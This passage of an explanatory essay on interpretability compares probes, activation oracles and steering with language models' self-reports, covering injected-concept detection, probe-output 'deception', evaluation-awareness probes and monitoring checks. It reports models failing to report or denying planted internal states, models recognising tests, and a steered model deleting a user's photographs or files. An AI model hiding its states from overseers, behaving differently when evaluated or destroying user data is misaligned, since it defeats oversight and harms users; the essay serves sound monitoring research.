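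In this approach, the observer shares its weights with the assistant, so training one changes the other. On one set of prompts, the assistant's median response shortened from 178 words to 140. Its score for answering follow-up questions itself rose from 0.776 to 0.892, and the activation oracle's score rose from 0.796 to 0.849. The training made the assistant easier to monitor, but the readings come from a somewhat different model than the original.

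The observer also learned only from the assistant's visible behaviour, so it might predict that behaviour without reading any internal state. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* does not rule this out. The method works for sycophancy because researchers can rerun the question without the user's opinion. They have no comparable way to get correct answers for training an observer to report whether the assistant is interested in a conversation.

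### Costs that move into the reader

With an oracle, the observer does not need to collect labeled examples of each new concept to build a readout. But to check whether the oracle's answers about interest are accurate, the observer still needs conversations in which the assistant's interest is known, or some substitute for that knowledge.

An oracle can also supply content that the observed model never computed. Suppose the assistant suggests two restaurants without considering how the user will react. The oracle might recover from the activations that the user dislikes fish and that the second restaurant serves it, and infer that the user will refuse. That may be a good prediction about the user, but it is wrong as a report of what the assistant expected. Questioning the assistant directly can also create the content being asked about, but in that case the assistant creates it rather than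 the oracle.

When a second model reads recorded activations, the wording of a question affects that model and not the one being observed, so the effect of wording is easier to measure. If the second model gives contradictory answers to "Is the assistant interested?" and "Is the assistant bored?" from the same recording, the contradiction comes from the second model. If the assistant contradicts itself when asked the same questions directly, each question may also have changed its state.

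An observer can run two more checks with the fixed recording. Swapping in activations from a bored reply with similar wording should change the oracle's answer, and the oracle should do better than a copy of the model that reads only the transcript. These checks would catch an oracle that answers from the text or from its own knowledge, but they could miss a blind spot. An oracle that never reports boredom would give the same answer to both recordings whether or not it had received the difference between them. To find a blind spot, the observer has to plant the state in the model and see whether the oracle reports it, as Bersia and Gaintseva did with secret words.

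## When the activations and the answer disagree

Suppose a probe scores the replies in the conversation about moving to a new city as bored, but the model rates its interest at 8 out of 9. The model may have misreported its state. The probe may be wrong, for example because it tracks formality instead of interest. The probe score and the rating may reflect the same assessment with different degrees of confidence, so that one is just above the midpoint of its scale and the other just below. Or they may measure different things. For example, the probe may measure the tone of the last reply, while the rating reflects a judgement of the whole conversation that the model made only when asked.

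All four explanations predict the same disagreement, so an observer can't tell them apart just by comparing the probe with the answer. The observer also needs a substitute for the ground truth, such as a known fact, a state planted in the model, or the model's later behaviour.

### Disagreements about facts

Researchers first studied these disagreements with factual questions. Probes often picked the right answer slightly more reliably than the model's output, and some researchers described the models as lying. *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) tested that interpretation on two early language models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J. It used yes-or-no questions from web searches (BoolQ), science exam questions reduced to one right and one wrong answer (SciQ), and true and false claims written by crowd workers (CREAK).

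The model's answer was measured by its probabilities for the two options, rescaled to add up to 1. The probe was a logistic regression trained to predict whether a candidate answer was correct from the final activation on a text containing the question followed by that answer. The probe isn't passive, because the text includes both.

Liu and colleagues then sorted the cases by whether each method gave the correct answer a probability under a third, over two thirds, or in between. In their example, the model is asked whether Sting is a police officer. It gives "yes" 0.70 and "no" 0.20, so the correct answer, "no", gets 0.20/0.90, or about 0.22. The probe gives "yes" a 0.1 chance of being correct. They call it "deception" when the probe is confidently right and the model confidently wrong, as here. They kept the word from earlier papers and don't claim that the model intends anything. If the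 model is confidently wrong and the probe is unsure, they call it confabulation. In heterogeneity, their last category, one method is confidently right and the other is unsure, so each does better on different questions.

| Dataset and model | Model's answer | Probe | Weighted average of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ, GPT2-XL | 61.8% | 62.9% | no gain |
| BoolQ, GPT-J | 61.8% | 62.5% | 62.7% |
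| SciQ, GPT2-XL | 76.1% | 78.8% | 79.7% |
| SciQ, GPT-J | 84.1% | 88.6% | 90.5% |
| CREAK, GPT2-XL | 51.1% | 63.5% | no gain |
| CREAK, GPT-J | 50.4% | 71.0% | 71.3% |

In most disagreements, at least one method had low confidence in its answer. The probes were also better calibrated than the model's output, meaning that answers they rated 70% likely were right about 70% of the time. On SciQ, averaging the two methods beat the probe alone, so the model's output contained information the probe missed.

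Only CREAK produced many cases of "deception", and there the model's answers were barely better than guessing. A model that favours "true" for every claim would score about 50% even if it gave true claims a somewhat higher probability than false ones, and a probe trained on labelled claims could learn to correct for this bias. Liu and colleagues used one prompt per experiment and thought a better one would probably change the results, especially on CREAK. The probe's access to labels also matters, because when they fine-tuned GPT2-XL on correct answers, its own answers beat the probe by 6.9 points on SciQ and 4.0 on CREAK, though the probe stayed 1.7 points ahead on BoolQ.

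For most classification tasks, asking a capable model is still the sensible default. A probe may be better because it takes almost no compute to run, because the model's answer can't be trusted, because labelled examples convey a distinction that is hard to put into a prompt, or because the model has the relevant information but states its confidence badly. If the probe and the answer disagree because the prompt doesn't convey the distinction, rewording it should bring the answer closer to the probe. If the cause is poor calibration, adjusting the scale or the threshold should be enough. If the model has learned to give a false answer, neither may help.

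GPT2-XL and GPT-J were not trained as assistants, so they had not learned to deny having internal states. The labels were also about the world rather than the model. Later researchers have studied assistants and planted the state themselves, and some of the disagreements they found are too large and consistent for calibration to explain.

### A planted concept and the wording of the question

In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) planted nine concepts, including cats, love and death, in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. They built a vector for each concept by contrasting prompts to talk about it with prompts to talk about anything. They added a vector at layers 21 to 42 of the model's 64 while it processed a first user message and a fixed first reply, and they stored the resulting keys and values. Then they removed the vector, asked in a second message whether the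 model detected an injected thought, started its answer with "The answer is", and measured the probability that the next word was "yes".

The wording of the conversation is the same with and without the injection, and the vector is gone by the time the model processes the question. The model can therefore detect the injection only through the stored keys and values.

With a plain description of the procedure, the average probability of "yes" was 0.2% without an injection and 0.3% with one. These probabilities rose to 0.8% and 39.9% when the researchers added a document to the first message. The document explains how a transformer can retrieve information from earlier activations and includes the abstract of Lindsey's paper on injected concepts. None of the other documents of about the same length (filler text, a cheerful piece on gardening and a history of human introspection) helped nearly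 as much with this description.

An accurate explanation isn't essential, though. The researchers scored each wording by balanced accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. The plain description reached 50.1% alone and 69.6% with the explanatory document. A false claim that they had fine-tuned the model's weights reached 84% with the same document. A vague question about whether some concept seemed "particularly salient" reached 68% with no document and 84% with meaningless filler text. In Llama 3.3 70B, the explanatory document lowered accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%, so the model was less likely to answer "yes" with an injection than without one.

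An observer who asked only the plain question would conclude that Qwen cannot detect the injection, while one who asked only the vague question would conclude that it usually can. The experimenters planted the same concepts in both cases, so the wording accounts for the difference. An observer also can't treat any wording as neutral, because the document that helped one model misled another.

Even when the model answers "no", its middle layers favour "yes". Pearson-Vogel and colleagues applied the logit lens at the token where the answer begins and found that runs with and without an injection start to differ around layer 48. In the runs with an injection, the probability of "yes" approaches 100% near layer 60, then falls sharply in the last two or three layers. This may be because training as an assistant teaches models to deny such things. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues did not test this,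 but they cite an experiment by Uzay Macar and colleagues (2026) on Gemma 3 27B. In that experiment, removing directions linked to refusal raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8% and false alarms from 0% to 7.3%.

The disagreement is between the middle and final layers of one forward pass that already contains the question, so this isn't a passive reading that contradicts the answer. The lens reads a token that comes after the question and checks for the word "yes", which means nothing without a question. A passive probe on the first turn could find the injected concept, since the experimenters put it there, but it wouldn't find a judgement about whether anyone had injected it.

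The "yes" in the middle layers may not be recognition either, because the injection may partly push the model towards "yes" wherever it is unsure. The injection hardly changed the answers to questions with obvious answers, such as whether humans can breathe underwater. But it shifted the answers to commonly misunderstood questions, such as whether snakes have eyelids, by up to 25.8 points, compared with at most 39.1 for the question about injection. Under several wordings, the answers to the misunderstood questions shifted more than the answer to the question about injection.

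A bias towards answering "yes" can't explain correct answers about which concept was injected. The model had to pick a number from a shuffled list of the nine concepts, and the researchers measured how much information its choice, read at layer 62, gave about the true concept. The best wording gave 1.66 bits, compared with $\log_2 9 \approx 3.17$ for perfect identification. The model identified programming almost every time, but never cats or bread. However, identification was best under a wording where detection was at chance. The injected concept could persist in the activations and make its own number more likely without the model detecting the injection.

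### Alterations that models do not report

A model could also answer "yes" because an alteration has visibly damaged its output. In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, Ferrara (2026) tested eight models of up to 15 billion parameters, altering some activations while a model processed an ordinary benchmark question and then asking it whether anything had changed. The study's several controls included sham runs, which altered nothing, so a model that always reports a change gets an AUROC of 0.5.

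As a further control, Ferrara made a random alteration and scaled it until it changed the next-token probabilities as much as the real one did. A model that detects only general disruption can't distinguish the two. Matching their lengths would not be enough, because a random alteration of the same length usually disrupts the output less. Finally, an unaltered copy of the model receives only the visible text, which shows how much of the answer can be inferred from that text.

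The models' reports distinguished altered runs from sham runs at about chance level, with an AUROC of about 0.5007 across 11,216 pairs in Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral 7B. Yet linear probes on the activations detected the alteration with 95.8% accuracy in Qwen and 75.0% in Mistral, and probes at deeper layers made no errors on 48 held-out cases. When Ferrara fine-tuned a copy of Qwen to report such alterations, the copy identified all 100 new ones and raised no false alarms in 100 sham runs.

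Part of the discrepancy depends on whether one reads the model's yes-or-no answer or its stated confidence. In essentially every run, Qwen2.5-7B answered that nothing had changed, which gives an AUROC of exactly 0.5. But it stated lower confidence after an alteration, and this confidence had an AUROC of 0.647.

The controls were less complete than the design called for. Only in Qwen2.5-7B did the random alteration have close to the same effect as the real one. In Mistral, the random alteration disrupted the output about 40% more. Many reports were also unreadable. Counting these as no evidence of a change, instead of dropping them, moved the main estimate by far more than its distance from chance. The data support the claim that the reports were too weak to use, but don't show precisely how weak they were.

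A random alteration may also be too artificial for a model to describe. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* therefore applies similar controls to a direction that Valen Tagliabue, Leonard Dung and Cameron Berg (2026) found by contrasting descriptions of pain with descriptions of fear, sadness and other states. The experiment added this direction at every token while a model read and answered a neutral task. The model was then asked in a new turn what had changed, and it processed the earlier conversation either with the direction still applied or as plain text.

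Qwen2.5-32B named pain in none of 2,880 trials with the direction applied. Among the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models, pain appeared in only one combination of model, wording and strength, where Llama 3.1 8B named it in 4 of 120 trials and in 3 of the same 120 from the text alone. A probe at the last token before the report told pain from sadness with 98% to 100% accuracy, compared with 58% to 77% from the text alone. (This is prompted probing, because the question comes before that token.)

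The pain direction also affected behaviour. The experimenters offered Qwen2.5-32B a button that deletes the user's photographs and another that turns on a desk lamp. It chose to delete the photographs in 80.2% of trials when steered with the pain direction, 29.2% with the sadness direction, 22.5% with a random direction, and in none without steering. Here the models' reports omitted something that a probe could decode and that changed what the models did.

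It is less clear that the missing word was "pain". When the experimenters steered Llama with the direction and had it complete sentences ending in "I feel:", at most steering strengths it usually wrote words such as "guilty" or "worthless", and it never used a word for physical pain at any strength. The only answers offered in the main question were pain, sadness, fear, a push without emotional content, or nothing, so a model could not have reported feeling worthless. But without an adapter trained to stop it from denying feelings, Qwen2.5-32B reported no change in every trial, which was wrong whatever one calls the direction.

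Removing the denial did not make the answers accurate. With the corresponding adapter and one of the wordings, Qwen2.5-7B reported a pattern with no emotional character in at least 90% of trials, including those in which nobody had altered anything.

Correct answers need checking as well. When the experimenters kept a strong pain direction active during both the question and the answer, Llama named pain in 37.8% of its reports about itself. But it also found pain in 38.3% of neutral passages that it was told someone else had written. The direction had made the model more likely to mention pain whatever it was describing, so the 37.8% is not evidence that the model was reporting its own state.

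### Whether the next answer is correct

Most observers can't plant the state they care about, but they can sometimes check a reading against what the model does next. The simplest check is whether its next answer is correct. A question-only probe reads the activation at the last token of a question, before the model starts to answer. To train one, researchers have the model answer many questions, grade the answers, and use the grades as labels. To compare the probe with the confidence the model later states, they can compute the AUROC of each against the same grades.

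The probe and the stated confidence can disagree without either being wrong. Suppose a model gets a certain question right 70% of the time. A probe that gives 0.7 before the model answers is perfectly calibrated. If the model then states 95% confidence when its answer is right and 20% when it is wrong, those ratings are also informative, but they apply to a particular answer that did not exist when the probe was applied. The ratings could have a higher AUROC simply because they are given after the answer.

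Gemma 3 27B seems to form its confidence on multiple-choice questions only after seeing the options, so a probe applied before the options may detect little of it. When a question-only probe does work, it may only be recognising difficult topics, as the probes for GPT-4o's wrong answers may have done. A classifier trained on the words of the question would show whether recognising those topics is enough to explain the probe's accuracy.

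If a probe predicts correctness better than a model's stated confidence does, that doesn't show that the model is hiding its doubts. The confidence ratings may be a good measure of something else, such as the model's readiness to stand by an answer, which Kumaran found they reflect.

### Evaluation awareness as a test case

Even choosing a label is difficult for evaluation awareness. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) built a direction from 16 pairs of prompts that mention either a real user or an AI evaluator, taken from earlier work by Tim Hua and colleagues. They tested it on six models with 7 to 49 billion parameters. At each model's best layer, the direction separated ordinary chats from questions in MASK, an honesty benchmark, with an AUROC above 0.7.

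They also had GPT-5.4 score 3,000 replies from each model to MASK questions, on a scale from 0 (no sign of evaluation awareness) to 3 (strategic adaptation to a test). At least 93.9% of each model's replies scored 0. At every layer, the correlation between a prompt's probe score and GPT-5.4's scores for the replies was below 0.19. In four of the six models, even the highest correlation was no better than those obtained with random directions.

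Low correlations are partly inevitable when almost all replies get the same score. If a share $p$ of replies scores above 0, and one ignores differences among those, then a probe that ranks every such reply above all the others reaches a rank correlation of only

$$\rho_{\max} = \sqrt{3\,p\,(1-p)}$$

This maximum is 0.41 for Olmo3-32B, where 6.1% of replies scored above 0, and 0.07 for Nemotron 49B, where 0.17% did. Both values are calculated with each reply as a separate case. AUROC doesn't have this ceiling and would be a better measure here, though the comparison with random directions still suggests that the probes predicted little.

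The probe's labels recorded only the source of each prompt, so the models may have recognised the MASK questions as tests without saying so, or may not have recognised them. Donnelly and colleagues can separate these possibilities better, because their fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B writes a section sign (§) when it recognises an evaluation. The table shows how well readings taken just before the model starts reasoning predicted that sign. The first column is for a direction from Hua and colleagues, and the others are for the best linear probe, Jacobian lens readout and activation oracle readout.

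| Test prompts | Published direction | Linear probe | Jacobian lens | Activation oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat (real user chats) | 0.477 | 0.794 | 0.821 | 0.562 |
| BBH (reasoning problems) | 0.931 | 0.850 | 0.777 | 0.716 |
| EvalAwareBench | 0.494 | 0.512 | 0.657 | 0.702 |
| Triggers | 0.443 | 0.527 | 0.516 | 0.517 |
| Median | 0.485 | 0.661 | 0.717 | 0.632 |

The four published or newly built directions based on contrasting prompts had medians between 0.45 and 0.56, and all four fell below 0.5 on WildChat. The BBH results are hard to interpret because each prompt began with either "Answer" or "Make", and that word alone predicted the sign with an AUROC of 0.973. Without BBH, the median of the best linear probe drops from 0.661 to 0.527. These figures are still optimistic because Donnelly and colleagues used the same results to pick the best of ten probes and the best lens and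 oracle readouts.

The section sign may mark something narrower than intended. It tended to appear on prompts where the original model had remarked that a question looked like a test item. It was slightly less common on prompts where the original model had remarked that someone might be testing its behaviour. A probe built from sentences about an AI evaluator could therefore measure something different from what the sign marks. That would explain some of the failures, but the probe would still not predict this model's behaviour well.

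The same published direction did better at steering than at prediction. Its AUROC on WildChat was 0.477, yet adding it across several layers raised the share of answers with the sign from 14.8% to 37.5%, and adding the opposite direction lowered it to 0.9%. Similarly, Heidari and colleagues found that unsteered probe scores predicted almost nothing, but steering with their direction raised the average awareness score of three models by about 0.2, 0.7 and 1.5 points.

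These results are compatible because a direction can control a behaviour and still be useless for predicting when it will occur. Steering can shift the activations by much more than they ordinarily vary between prompts. A probe can only use that ordinary variation, most of which may come from topic or style.

### Which checks can settle a disagreement

**Planted states.** Planting a state in a model can show that the model's answer is wrong or that a probe has missed the change. But the comparison favours the probe, because experimenters usually plant a state by adding the same vector every time, and a linear probe is good at finding such a consistent difference. Experimenters also know which vector they added but not necessarily what to call it, as the words about guilt show.

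Even if a fine-tuned copy of a model reports a state perfectly, the original may have been unable to report it. In the pain experiments, an adapter trained to report six directions in Qwen2.5-7B named them correctly every time, but it named five new ones correctly in at most 6% of trials and called sadness "pain" every time. The training had apparently taught the model labels for particular vectors. The adapter's accuracy on the six trained directions shows that the information reaches the place where the answer forms, which a probe also shows, but not that the untrained model could put it into words.

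A text-only baseline can show whether a reading needed the activations, but the result depends on what the model reading the text is asked. Models given only the text of answers written under the strongest pain direction, and asked about their own state, named pain in 5 of 1,800 trials. When an unsteered model judged such answers as someone else's writing, it found pain in 15% to 79% of them, depending on which model had written them. A baseline that used only the first question would greatly underestimate how much the text reveals.

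The model's later behaviour can show whether the activations or the answer predicted it better, which is often all a safety monitor needs. It is weaker evidence about which one describes the internal state, because other factors also affect what the model does. In a related test, the pain direction led Qwen2.5-32B to press a button that deleted the user's files in 67.3% of trials when the description listed that button first, and in 9.4% when it came second.

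Steering is most informative about a disagreement when it changes the answer but not the action, or the action but not the answer. In the file-lock case, steering along the direction that controls the answer barely affects the command. Steering can't show that the probe's scores on unaltered text are accurate.

If the reading from the activations correlates weakly with the model's answers, or the two move in opposite directions over a conversation, that shows only that they differ. The same is true when a probe can tell two datasets apart but the model gives the same answers for both. If rewording a question reverses the answer while the internal state stays the same, at least one of the answers is wrong, but the reversal doesn't show which.

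Martorell and Bianchi have already done half of a decisive test for the conversation about moving. They steered the last reply in LLaMA 3.2 3B along the interest direction, and the rating hardly changed. That would be a misreport if the direction represents interest, but an accurate report if the direction represents only an interested tone. The other half would be to steer the reply in the same way and see whether the model becomes more likely to continue the conversation when offered a different task.
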